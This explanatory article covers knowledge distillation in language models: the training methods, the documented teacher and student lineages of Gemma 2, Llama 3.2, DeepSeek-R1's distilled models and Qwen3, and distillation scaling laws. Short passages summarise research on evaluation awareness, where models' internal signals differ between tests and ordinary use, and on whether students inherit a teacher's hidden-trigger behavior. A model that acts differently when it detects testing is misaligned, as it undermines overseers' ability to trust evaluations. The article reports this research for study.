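# Distilled language models and the link between model size, capability and behavior

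## What is distillation, and how can it separate a model's size from its abilities and behavior?

Distillation is a way of training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually much larger, and the usual aim is a small model that imitates it well but is cheaper to run for millions of users. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name, building on earlier work in which Rich Caruana and his collaborators had compressed a group of models into one. Distillation is now routine for language models. Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 all include small models made with the help of distillation, and DeepSeek released a set of distilled models alongside its R1 reasoning model.

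Hinton and colleagues thought the idea had been held back because people tend to identify what a network knows with its particular weights, which makes it hard to see how that knowledge could move into a network of another shape. They proposed thinking of the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a much smaller network can copy, at least in part.

### What size is supposed to predict

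A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and repeats. It computes these probabilities using learned numbers called weights, or parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters. The label 8B means eight billion, though such labels are approximate. Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024) lists about 2.6 billion parameters for the "2B" model, including 590 million in the table that turns tokens into vectors. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) exclude that table from their parameter counts in *Distillation Scaling Laws*.

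Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, code and articles. The resulting base model continues text fluently but doesn't consistently behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers teach it to do so by fine-tuning it on example conversations, and then often apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, rates the answers. Most of a chat model's refusals come from post-training. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point in training.

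Capability is how well a model can perform a task, such as solving an equation or fixing a program. A disposition is a stable tendency in its behavior, such as refusing harmful requests or accepting a risk of harm to reach a goal. A model may be able to explain how to pick a lock but still decline to do so.

Capability follows size closely enough for people to write down formulas. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, falls roughly as a power of the parameter count N, as *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) summarizes the earlier work. Busbridge and colleagues use a fuller version:

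L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here D is the number of training tokens, E is the minimum that remains however large N and D become, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. So even without distillation, performance depends on training data as well as size, and a small model can partly compensate for its size by training on more text. But when a developer scales N and D together, performance follows a smooth curve, so researchers can train a few small, cheap models and predict how a larger, more expensive one will perform.

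Safety researchers would like to predict a model's behavior from its size, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. For example, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined whether models' internal activations differ between a test and ordinary use. Across 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27B to 70B parameters, it found that the signal distinguishing the two grew with model size. The paper proposed using the fitted curve to forecast deceptive behavior in larger models.

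Other behaviors change less predictably with size. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) argues that alignment has no laws comparable to the scaling laws for capability, and collects published trends that point in different directions. Larger models flatter users more, but larger models trained with RLHF were harder to provoke into bad behavior. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts built to defeat a model's safety training, showed no relation to size within model families between 7B and 70B parameters.

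### Logit distillation

In ordinary pretraining every position in a text has a single right answer, namely the token that actually came next. Its target probability is 1 and everything else gets 0. Logit distillation replaces that target with the teacher's full list of probabilities. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.) Both models read the same text, which can be any web page. At each position the training program takes the teacher's probability for every token x in the vocabulary and computes

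loss = −Σ P_teacher(x) · log P_student(x)

and then adjusts the student's weights to bring this down. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

Suppose the text reads "She poured the milk into the", the next word is "glass", and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The table compares three possible students with a teacher, using natural logarithms.

| | glass | cup | engine | Loss if "glass" is the only right answer | Loss against the teacher's probabilities | Reverse KL (explained below) |
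|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Close student | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Confused student | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 1.47 | 0.90 |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 0.44 |

If "glass" is the only right answer for where someone pours milk, a student model that gives a close answer gets the same score as one that answers "engine". Scoring them against the teacher's probabilities separates the two.

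Distillation also corrects the student differently from ordinary training. Training moves each raw score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own. For the confused student, the single right answer raises "glass" by 0.40 and lowers "engine" by 0.35, but it also wrongly lowers "cup" by 0.05. The teacher's probabilities leave "glass" unchanged, raise "cup" by 0.33 and lower "engine" by 0.33. Ordinary training would eventually correct "cup" through other passages in which the milk goes into a cup, but distillation needs only this one.

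Hinton and colleagues made the same point with pictures: a good classifier may give a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot. When the teacher is so confident that the small probabilities hardly affect the loss, they divide the logits of both models by a number above 1, the temperature, which flattens the probabilities and brings the small ones back into play. (For language models, Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at a temperature of 1, with no flattening.)

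"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes a test on handwritten digits in which a small network's ability improved without any change in its size. A large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when it learned from the correct labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened probabilities. The baseline of 146 is a little unfair because that network had none of the usual protections against overfitting, but the drop is still large.

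*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* also tested a student whose training set contained no images of a 3. After correction of a single number that made the student too unlikely to answer "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. So a student can learn something that no training example shows, which matters a good deal when what it learns is a tendency to behave in a certain way.

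### Response distillation

Developers often can't see the teacher's probabilities because a company offers the teacher only through a paid interface that returns text. Response distillation needs only that text. A developer sends prompts to the teacher, saves the answers, and fine-tunes the student on them with the ordinary loss, which treats each token the teacher wrote as the only right answer. Kim and Rush introduced this method in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). *StatLLaMA* (2026) is a recent example, a statistics model whose developers built its training set through a teacher's interface.

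The student sees only sampled text. In the milk example, the teacher would write "cup" in about 38 answers out of 100, and over enough samples the student learns what the full probabilities would have taught it. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sampling as an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. But rare outputs can take many samples to appear. "Engine" turns up about twice in a hundred answers, and a behavior that only an unusual prompt brings out may never turn up. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested this with teachers that refused almost every time a hidden trigger appeared. Students trained on sampled sequences inherited little of this behavior, while students trained on logits could inherit substantially more.

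The other weakness is that the student trains on text the teacher wrote but must later continue its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training, and it makes more errors. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a beginner gets into.

### On-policy distillation

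Here the student writes and the teacher only scores. The student answers a prompt. The teacher then reads the answer and computes, for each token, how likely it would have been to write that token at that point. Tokens that the teacher finds much less likely than the student did become less likely, and tokens that the teacher favors become more likely. The usual objective, as *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sets it out, adds up the following quantity over every position in the student's own text:

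KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ P_student(x) · [log P_student(x) − log P_teacher(x)]

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. This version is called "reverse" because it is weighted by the student's probabilities. The forward version is weighted by the teacher's, and minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing the logit loss above.

In practice, developers mostly score only the token the student happened to write. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that this score is right on average. If the confused student writes "engine", the score is log 0.02 − log 0.35, or about −2.9. "Cup" scores about +2.0, and "glass" scores zero.

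Which student scores better depends on the direction of the divergence. The narrow student in the table, which says "glass" nearly every time, does worst of the three against the teacher's probabilities, but its reverse KL is 0.44, better than the confused student's 0.90. Reverse KL penalizes a student for favoring what the teacher would not write but, as *Muted Distillation* (2026) notes, not for dropping options to which the teacher gives some probability.

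On-policy distillation therefore depends heavily on where the student begins, because tokens that the student never writes are never scored. For this reason, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, start from students that can already write adequately. They also tried forward KL on student-written text and found that the best choice of divergence depends on the task. The common practice of using forward KL on the teacher's text and reverse KL on the student's text is thus partly convention, as *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* argues.

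Developers combine these forms. The two smaller Gemma 2 models were pretrained with logit distillation, and Gemma 2's post-training used both answers written mostly by a larger model and distillation on the student's own text.

### Starting checkpoint, teacher and prompts

A student's behavior may depend partly on the checkpoint it started from, its teacher, and the prompts it trained on. An experiment by Thinking Machines shows all three influences. The company fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model that scored 85% on an instruction-following test, on its internal documents. The score fell to 45%, although the fine-tuning was not meant to make the model less obedient. When chat data made up 30% of the training mix, the score fell only to 79%. The company then ran on-policy distillation on general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, and the score recovered to 83%.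 Meanwhile, the model's score on a quiz about the documents rose from 18% to 41%. The experiment covered only one model and one company's documents, and following instructions is not the same as refusing harmful ones. Still, the model's behavior and knowledge both changed substantially while its parameter count stayed at eight billion.

Suppose a developer wants an 8B student model that is good at mathematics, and plans to count how many of 100 harmful requests it refuses.

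- **Checkpoint.** The developer starts from a chat-tuned model that refuses 95 of the requests and trains it on a large teacher's solutions to math problems. Some refusals wear away and it ends at 80. Had the developer started from the base model, which refuses 10, the same teacher and the same problems might have left it at 12.
- **Teacher.** The developer starts from the base model and adds a few thousand harmful requests to the math problems. A cautious teacher answers them with refusals, and the student learns to refuse 90 of the 100. A compliant teacher answers them helpfully, and the student refuses 3.
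- **Prompts.** The harmful requests come out again. Now the cautious teacher and the compliant one write much the same mathematics, and the student should end near 12 with either.

The prediction for that last case is a guess. *Imprinting* (2026) reports that students distilled on ordinary tasks from harm-avoiding and harm-accepting versions of the same teacher shifted in opposite directions, though the effect was weaker and less consistent for one of the two teacher families.

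### What a trend against size would then measure

These invented students are all 8B models, so on a plot of refusals against size they sit in one vertical column, at 3, 12, 80 and 90. A point's height depends on choices that the horizontal axis does not show. A size trend is a line fitted through such points, with some measured behavior plotted against the logarithm of parameter count. If the same recipe produced every model on the plot, the slope is a reasonable estimate of the effect of adding parameters. Canale therefore asks for at least five sizes with the same data and recipe, and warns that otherwise size and recipe are confounded.

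Distillation confounds comparisons across model sizes more than random noise would, because the training recipe tends to change with size. Developers distill their small models and have to train the largest one some other way. In Gemma 2, the 2B and 9B models are distilled in pretraining and the 27B model is not. Manek (2026) measured evaluation awareness across that family in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. The signal fell as the models grew, from 0.756 at 2B to 0.660 at 9B and 0.586 at 27B, where 0.5 is chance. In the 15-model study, the signal rose with size. Three models cannot show that distillation is the reason for the difference, and in Qwen 2.5, which Manek also tested, the signal went up and down as size increased.

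If size, capability and behavior no longer change together, a trend plotted against model size could reflect the effect of parameter count, the influence of the particular teachers and checkpoints used for the small models, or a mix of the two that varies from one set of models to the next.

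## Which well-known small models are distilled, and from what?

Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all described how they distilled their small open-weight models, but they used the teacher at different stages. Google and Meta used it during pretraining, when the student learned to match a larger model's predictions on web pages and code, and trained the student to be an assistant afterwards. DeepSeek and Alibaba distilled into small models that had already finished pretraining. These students learn to be assistants largely from the teacher, so their safety behavior should depend more on what the teacher wrote and on how the starting checkpoint behaved.

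### Gemma 2

Google's Gemma team turned to distillation because longer training was bringing smaller and smaller gains. According to *Gemma 2*, recent small models had needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve on the state of the art by less than one or two percent. The team hoped that training on a teacher model's probabilities would have a similar effect to training on more text than the team had.

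The 2B model learned from 2 trillion tokens and the 9B model from 8 trillion. The team estimates that both amounts are more than 50 times the compute-optimal one, which is the amount of text that gives the best model when a developer splits a fixed computing budget between parameters and data. The 27B model learned from 13 trillion tokens without a teacher. The three models therefore differ in training method and amount of training text as well as size.

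To test whether distillation helped, the team trained a 2B model twice on 500 billion tokens, once without a teacher and once with a 7B teacher. Averaged over three benchmarks, the model trained without a teacher scored 60.3 and the distilled one scored 67.7. The team also trained smaller students and measured their perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better).

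| Student size | Perplexity, trained normally | Perplexity, distilled from a 7B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 200M | 23 | 21 |
| 400M | 19 | 17 |
| 1B | 17 | 15 |

The gain stays at two points across the range, and the distilled 400M model matches an undistilled model two and a half times its size. This is good evidence that distillation helps, but it doesn't measure how much it helped the models Google released, which had a different teacher and, for the 2B model, four times as much training text. The new 2B model averaged 50.0 on eight benchmarks against 44.0 for the first Gemma 2B, despite training on 2 trillion tokens rather than 3 trillion. This is weaker evidence for distillation because Google also changed the network's design between the two generations.

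Later papers sometimes name the 27B model as the teacher of the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models, but Google never explicitly does. When *Gemma 2* introduces the method, it describes the teacher only as "a large language model". The best evidence for the 27B model is the team's explanation that, in its tests, it chose a 7B teacher for the 2B student to keep a ratio similar to "our target distillation from 27B to 9B". This strongly supports a 27B teacher for the 9B model, although the "target" could be a plan that changed, and it leaves the 2B model's teacher open. Another remark is harder to reconcile with a 27B teacher. The team writes that the smaller students in its tests, which are 7 to 35 times smaller than their teacher, imitate the gap between the final teacher and its students. A 27B teacher would be about ten times the size of the 2B model but only three times the size of the 9B model.

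The chat version of the 27B model was probably distilled too, although its pretraining was not. *Gemma 2* describes one post-training recipe for the whole family and identifies the teacher only as "a larger model". If the 27B model also went through this recipe, its teacher was larger than any Gemma 2 model, and Google doesn't name it.

Google documents safety training at every model size. The team filtered unsafe material out of the pretraining text, removed toxic or unsafe answers from the synthetic data, and used fine-tuning and RLHF to steer the chat models away from harms including hate speech, self-harm and instructions for dangerous activities. It also removed examples of "mistaken self-identification", presumably answers in which a model gave the wrong name for itself, a common problem when one model is trained on another's text.

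### Llama 3.2

To make its small text models, released in September 2024 with about 1.2 and 3.2 billion parameters, Meta started by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing parts of the trained network. According to Meta's announcement, it did this in a single pass of structured pruning, which removes whole components, such as neurons or layers, rather than individual weights scattered through the network. The result is an ordinary network that is smaller and faster.

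Pruning damages a model because the remaining weights had adjusted to work with the ones removed. Meta repaired the damage with more pretraining, on up to 9 trillion tokens, that included distillation. According to the Llama 3.2 model card, the 1B and 3B models learned from the logits of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets for each token, to recover performance after pruning. The card doesn't specify whether the teachers were base or chat versions, though their use in pretraining suggests base.

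Llama 3.1 8B is both the starting checkpoint of these students and one of their teachers. A Gemma 2 student has no documented earlier checkpoint and seems to have learned from its teacher since the start of training.

Meta post-trained the models much as it had Llama 3.1, in several rounds. Each round combined fine-tuning on example answers, rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best) and direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The model card describes the 1B and 3B chat models as aligned for both helpfulness and safety, so they had safety training of their own.

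In its model card, Meta warns developers that systems built on small models will have a different balance of safety and helpfulness from systems built on larger ones. For chemical and biological weapons, though, Meta relied on tests of Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, reasoning that the 1B and 3B models are less capable derivatives. That is a reasonable argument about capability, since a student that knows less than its teacher can give less help, but it would not work for a disposition such as refusing.

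### The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

DeepSeek released six distilled models in January 2025, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their teacher, R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design known as mixture of experts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the five steps DeepSeek used to build R1, which help explain what the students learned.

1. DeepSeek took its pretrained model, V3-Base, and applied reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed languages.
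2. The team collected thousands of R1-Zero's solutions, had people and another model rewrite them in a more conversational style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on them.
3. It applied reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
4. It had the resulting checkpoint solve a large set of problems, kept only correct solutions, mixed in general chat data, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole collection.
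5. It ran a last stage of reinforcement learning. Rewards for helpfulness and safety entered only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps.

The students trained on the collection from step 4, which holds 804,745 samples. About three quarters are mathematics (395,285) and code (211,129). Science and logic add roughly 10,000 each, and 177,812 are general. The samples average 5,355 tokens, so the whole set is about 4.3 billion tokens, and each student made two or three passes through it. The 2B Gemma model was trained with its teacher on more than 400 times as much text as the set contains, but that was pretraining, whereas DeepSeek was adding a way of reasoning to models that could already write.

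The finished R1 seems to have written little or none of the text that its students learned from, although DeepSeek's summary of the distillation describes these samples as generated with R1. According to DeepSeek's fuller description, the reasoning samples came from the checkpoint that existed after step 3. Much of the general data was left over from the training of DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, and V3 also wrote the reasoning for some of the questions in that data. Each student is closer to a small copy of R1 as it stood after step 4, since both were trained on the same data for the same number of passes.

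This matters for safety because R1's safety training came in step 5. For that step, DeepSeek built a separate reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe, which scored both R1's reasoning and its final answer. The training prompts included 12,000 questions meant to test harmlessness. The students got none of this training, because they had "only SFT" (supervised fine-tuning) and no reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says it wanted to show what distillation could do and left reinforcement learning to other researchers.

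The students may have learned some safety behavior from the V3 data, which could contain refusals because V3 is a chat model with its own post-training. However, DeepSeek lists only writing, factual questions, translation, questions about the model itself and software engineering as kinds of data. DeepSeek's safety tests cover R1 but not the students, so they don't show whether the students learned any safety behavior. On DeepSeek's own service, R1 also has a filter in which a second model reviews suspicious conversations, but people who download a student don't get that filter.

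What each student was before distillation is the point on which later papers go wrong most often. DeepSeek lists the starting checkpoints as follows.

| Student | Starting checkpoint | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.0001 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.00008 |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.00007 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.00006 |
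| Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00005 |
| Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.00002 |

Five of the students descend from base checkpoints, and the 70B student descends from a chat model. This is clear from the source models' names, because Alibaba and Meta add "Instruct" to the names of their chat-tuned releases and leave it off the base ones. The license notes in DeepSeek's model card also trace the 8B student to "Llama3.1-8B-Base". DeepSeek's heading for the middle column, "Base Model", is not enough to identify base checkpoints, since the column includes the 70B student's source, which has "Instruct" in its name. Meta released Llama 3.3 only as an instruct model, so there was no base version to use.

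DeepSeek's introduction claims that the students outperform "their original instruction-tuned counterparts". For five of the students, these counterparts are separate models that Alibaba or Meta trained from the same base checkpoint as the student, though readers could easily mistake them for the students' starting points.

Other papers also misdescribe DeepSeek's students. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) describes the 8B student as a 36-layer model built on Qwen2.5, but the only 8B student on DeepSeek's list is built on Llama. Qwen3-8B does have 36 layers, so the model in the paper may be DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a separate model that DeepSeek made from a Qwen3 base checkpoint in May 2025. *ChatAD* (2026) credits the 7B student with improvements from DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and with Qwen's strength at following instructions. DeepSeek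 did run reinforcement learning on that student in a side experiment about language mixing, but it describes the released students as fine-tuned only. The 7B student also started from a mathematics model that had not been tuned for chat.

A student's starting model affects how to interpret safety comparisons. If Distill-Llama-8B refuses less often than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, distillation did not remove the refusals, because the student never had Meta's safety training. The 70B student did start from a model with that training, so comparing the two shows how distillation changed its refusals. DeepSeek warns that further fine-tuning can weaken a public model's protections, and the 70B student was made by such fine-tuning.

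The six students also differ in more than size, so they are not a clean size series. They were trained on the same data, but the two smallest started from mathematics models, the middle ones from general models, and two of the six from Llama models. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is five times higher for the smallest student than for the largest.

### Qwen3

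Alibaba's Qwen team pretrained all its Qwen3 models first and distilled afterwards. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers six dense models, from 0.6B to 32B parameters, and two mixture-of-experts models. The smaller of these two, 30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token. The larger, 235B-A22B, has 235 billion, with 22 billion active. Either number could be called the model's size, so anyone plotting results against size has to choose one.

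Every Qwen3 base model went through the same three stages of pretraining: more than 30 trillion tokens of general text, then about 5 trillion with a larger share of science, code and reasoning, then hundreds of billions in long documents. The team adjusted the learning rate and batch size for each model but did not train any of them on a teacher's probabilities. The training recipe therefore varies much less with size in the Qwen3 base models than in the Gemma 2 family.

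The Qwen3 base models still learned from other models' text. The Qwen team used Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code, and to extract and clean up the text of scanned documents. This is a mild form of response distillation, in which the student trains on a teacher's writing mixed in with other text. Because all the Qwen3 base models trained on this data, it should distort comparisons between sizes less than distilling only the small ones would.

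In post-training the family splits. The 32B and 235B-A22B models went through four stages:

- **Cold start.** The team fine-tuned the models on long reasoning answers written by QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model.
- **Reasoning.** It applied reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems whose answers a program or reference could check.
- **Two modes.** Further fine-tuning taught the models to answer either with visible reasoning or without it.
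- **General behavior.** A last round of reinforcement learning rewarded performance on more than 20 kinds of task.

The other six models (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 30B-A3B) did not go through these four stages but learned from the two that had. The team first fine-tuned them on answers the teachers had written in both modes, then used on-policy distillation. In the team's preliminary experiments, this gave better results than putting a small model through the four stages and took a tenth of the computing time.

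The Qwen team lists the teacher for its smaller Qwen3 models as "Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B" and doesn't specify which teacher was used for which student, though many accounts name only the 235B model. The difference could matter to anyone tracing a behavior, since two teachers that went through the same training stages can still refuse different requests.

The Qwen3 report barely mentions safety. The last training stage covers instruction following, formatting, user preferences, tool use and specialized tasks. The team labeled its pretraining data for safety, among other qualities, to filter and mix the text. The reward model for user preferences was trained on human judgments, which may well have favored some refusals. But the team describes no safety training stage for the students or their teachers, so the report gives little idea where a small Qwen3 model's refusal of a harmful request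 would come from.

Qwen3-8B, which Thinking Machines used as both student and teacher in its experiment, was itself distilled from a larger Qwen3 model. The instruction-following ability it lost and regained in that experiment came partly from the larger model, which had learned to reason from QwQ-32B.

### Closed models and unrecorded teachers

Companies that keep their weights private usually disclose less about where their small models come from. Google is a partial exception. *Gemma 2* briefly mentions that Gemini 1.5 also used distillation, and Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 identifies the much larger Pro model as the teacher of the fast, cheap Flash model. Google hasn't published a parameter count for either, so Flash can't appear on a plot against size, even though its teacher is known.

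Open models can also learn from closed ones without anyone planning it. DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base on web pages and e-books and added no synthetic text on purpose. But it found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and says V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from them. DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, and the six R1 students learned from text that R1 wrote. A lineage drawn from developers' reports shows the teachers they chose, but any model trained on the recent web probably has others.

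### The lineages side by side

The table gives the recorded lineage of each student.

| Student | Size | Starting checkpoint | Teacher | Form of distillation | Documented safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.6B and 9.2B | None named | An unnamed large model, probably Gemma 2 27B for the 9B; an unnamed larger model in post-training | Logit distillation in pretraining; response and on-policy distillation in post-training | Data filtering, fine-tuning and RLHF |
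| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 1.2B and 3.2B | Llama 3.1 8B, pruned | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Logit distillation in pretraining | Several rounds of post-training for helpfulness and safety |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B | 1.5B and 7B | Qwen2.5-Math, base | An intermediate R1 checkpoint for reasoning; DeepSeek-V3 for part of the rest | Response distillation | None |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 32B | 14B and 32B | Qwen2.5, base | Same as above | Response distillation | None |
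| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Same as above | Response distillation | None |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70B | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Same as above | Response distillation | None by DeepSeek; Meta's, in the starting checkpoint |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B | As named | Qwen3 base model of the same size | Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B | Response, then on-policy distillation | No stage described |
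| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B, with 3B active | Qwen3-30B-A3B, base | Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B | Response, then on-policy distillation | No stage described |

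## How much capability can a small model gain without growing, and what stays tied to size?

DeepSeek's students are a good first case to measure because anyone can download the undistilled models they came from and run the same tests on both. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested the two smallest students this way, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, lists scores for the larger ones. The table below combines both sets of scores, which date from early 2025 and show the percentage of problems solved. AIME 2024 is a thirty-problem mathematics competition for high-school students, and MATH-500 has 500 competition problems.

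| Model | Size | Training added to the pretrained model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 1.5B | Alibaba's chat tuning | 12.0 | 74.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5B | Distillation | 28.7 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7B | None | 20.7 | 64.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7B | Distillation | 52.3 | 94.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14B | Distillation | 69.7 | 93.9 |
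| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | 32B | Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32B | Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 79.8 | 97.3 |

The distilled 7B model solved two and a half times as many AIME problems as the checkpoint it started from, and scored about the same as a 32B model that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher. Differences of a few points on this exam mean little, because scores vary between runs. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that the distilled 32B model's AIME 2024 score ranged from 60 to 80 over the first 25 runs. The 7B model's gain of more than 30 points over its starting checkpoint is too large to be noise of this kind.

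Among the students, the score rises with size from 28.7 at 1.5B to 52.3 at 7B and 69.7 at 14B, and then levels off. In *DeepDistill* (2025), the 70B student scored 70.0 on AIME 2024, slightly below the 32B student. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the 32B student scored 57.2 and the 70B student 57.5. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning, scored 63.4, and R1 itself 65.9. The *DeepDistill* team also trained a 32B model on a large set of reasoning examples graded by difficulty, and it reached 64.2. On this coding benchmark, better training text added seven points at 32B, while more than doubling the parameters added only 0.3.

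These comparisons mix several differences, since DeepSeek's students came from different families and starting checkpoints. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, September 2026) reports a cleaner comparison. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a model keeps learning to predict the next token, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. The researchers took one 1B model through this stage with and without a 7B teacher, then gave both versions the same post-training. The version without a teacher solved 67.0% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and the distilled version solved 76.2%. On the harder MATH problems, they scored 12.6 and 18.0. The teacher was the only planned difference between the two versions, so distillation can raise reasoning scores at a fixed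 size.

### How good the teacher should be

Developers also need to know which teacher to use and how much of their computing budget to spend on it. Busbridge and colleagues studied this by training students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They used logit distillation throughout pretraining, with no ordinary next-token training mixed in, and measured each student's loss on web text. They fitted this formula to the results:

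L_S = L_T + M · (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

M = (1/L_T^c₀) · (1 + (L_T/(d₁·L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁·f₁)

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses, N_S is the student's size, and D_S is the number of tokens it learns from. L̃_S is the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%, including those of models stronger than the ones used in the fit.

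The student's loss is the teacher's loss, L_T, plus a gap. The gap is smaller if the student is larger or trains on more text. It is also scaled by a multiplier, M, which grows as the teacher gets better, because a small model has more trouble imitating a very good one. Improving the teacher lowers L_T but raises M, and past some point the rise in M outweighs the drop in L_T, so the student's loss goes up. Busbridge and colleagues call this effect the capacity gap.

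To illustrate the effect with invented constants, let c₀ be 2 and treat the rest of M as 1, which is nearly right when the teacher is much stronger than the student. Then L_S = L_T + R/L_T², where R stands for everything that depends on the student's size and data. Let R be 4 for a small student and 2 for a larger one.

| Teacher's loss | Small student's loss | Larger student's loss |
|---|---|---|
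| 2.5 | 3.14 | 2.82 |
| 2.0 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 1.6 | 3.16 | 2.38 |
| 1.4 | 3.44 | 2.42 |

The small student does best with a teacher whose loss is 2.0, and a better teacher lowers its performance. The larger student can use a teacher with a loss of 1.6. This matches the pattern in the real fit, where the best teacher's loss falls as a power of the student's size. He and colleagues also saw a capacity gap. Before post-training, their 1B student reached 57.8% on GSM8K with a 7B teacher and only 52.7% with a 13B teacher.

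The teacher's size does not appear in the formula. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time can replace a large one trained briefly. This is useful because a large teacher is expensive to run. Let F(N) be the cost of passing one token through a model with N parameters, which is roughly proportional to N. Training costs about three times as much per token, so the whole project costs

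3·F(N_S)·D_S + F(N_T)·D_S + 3·F(N_T)·D_T

The first term is the compute for training the student, the middle one is for the teacher's scoring of the student's text, and the last is for pretraining the teacher on D_T tokens. Scoring takes about as much compute as training the student when the teacher is three times the student's size, as Gemma 2 27B would be for the 9B model, and more than three times as much when the teacher is ten times the size.

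Busbridge and colleagues worked out the best way to divide a budget that has to pay for all three.

| Student | Total budget, in arithmetic operations | Best division |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 3B | Up to about 10²¹ | Mostly the teacher's pretraining |
| Up to about 3B | Above about 10²⁵ | Half on training the student and half on scoring, with much less on the teacher's pretraining |
| Above about 10B | Up to about 10²¹ | Mostly the student's training |
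| Above about 10B | Above about 10²⁵ | Equal thirds |

Real projects tend to fall between these budgets. Ordinary training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training the student alone took about 3 × 10²² operations for Gemma 2 2B and 4 × 10²³ for the 9B model. The larger budgets are extrapolations, since 10²⁵ operations would be enough for ordinary training of a 1B model on more than a quadrillion tokens, thousands of times more text than any model in the study was trained on.

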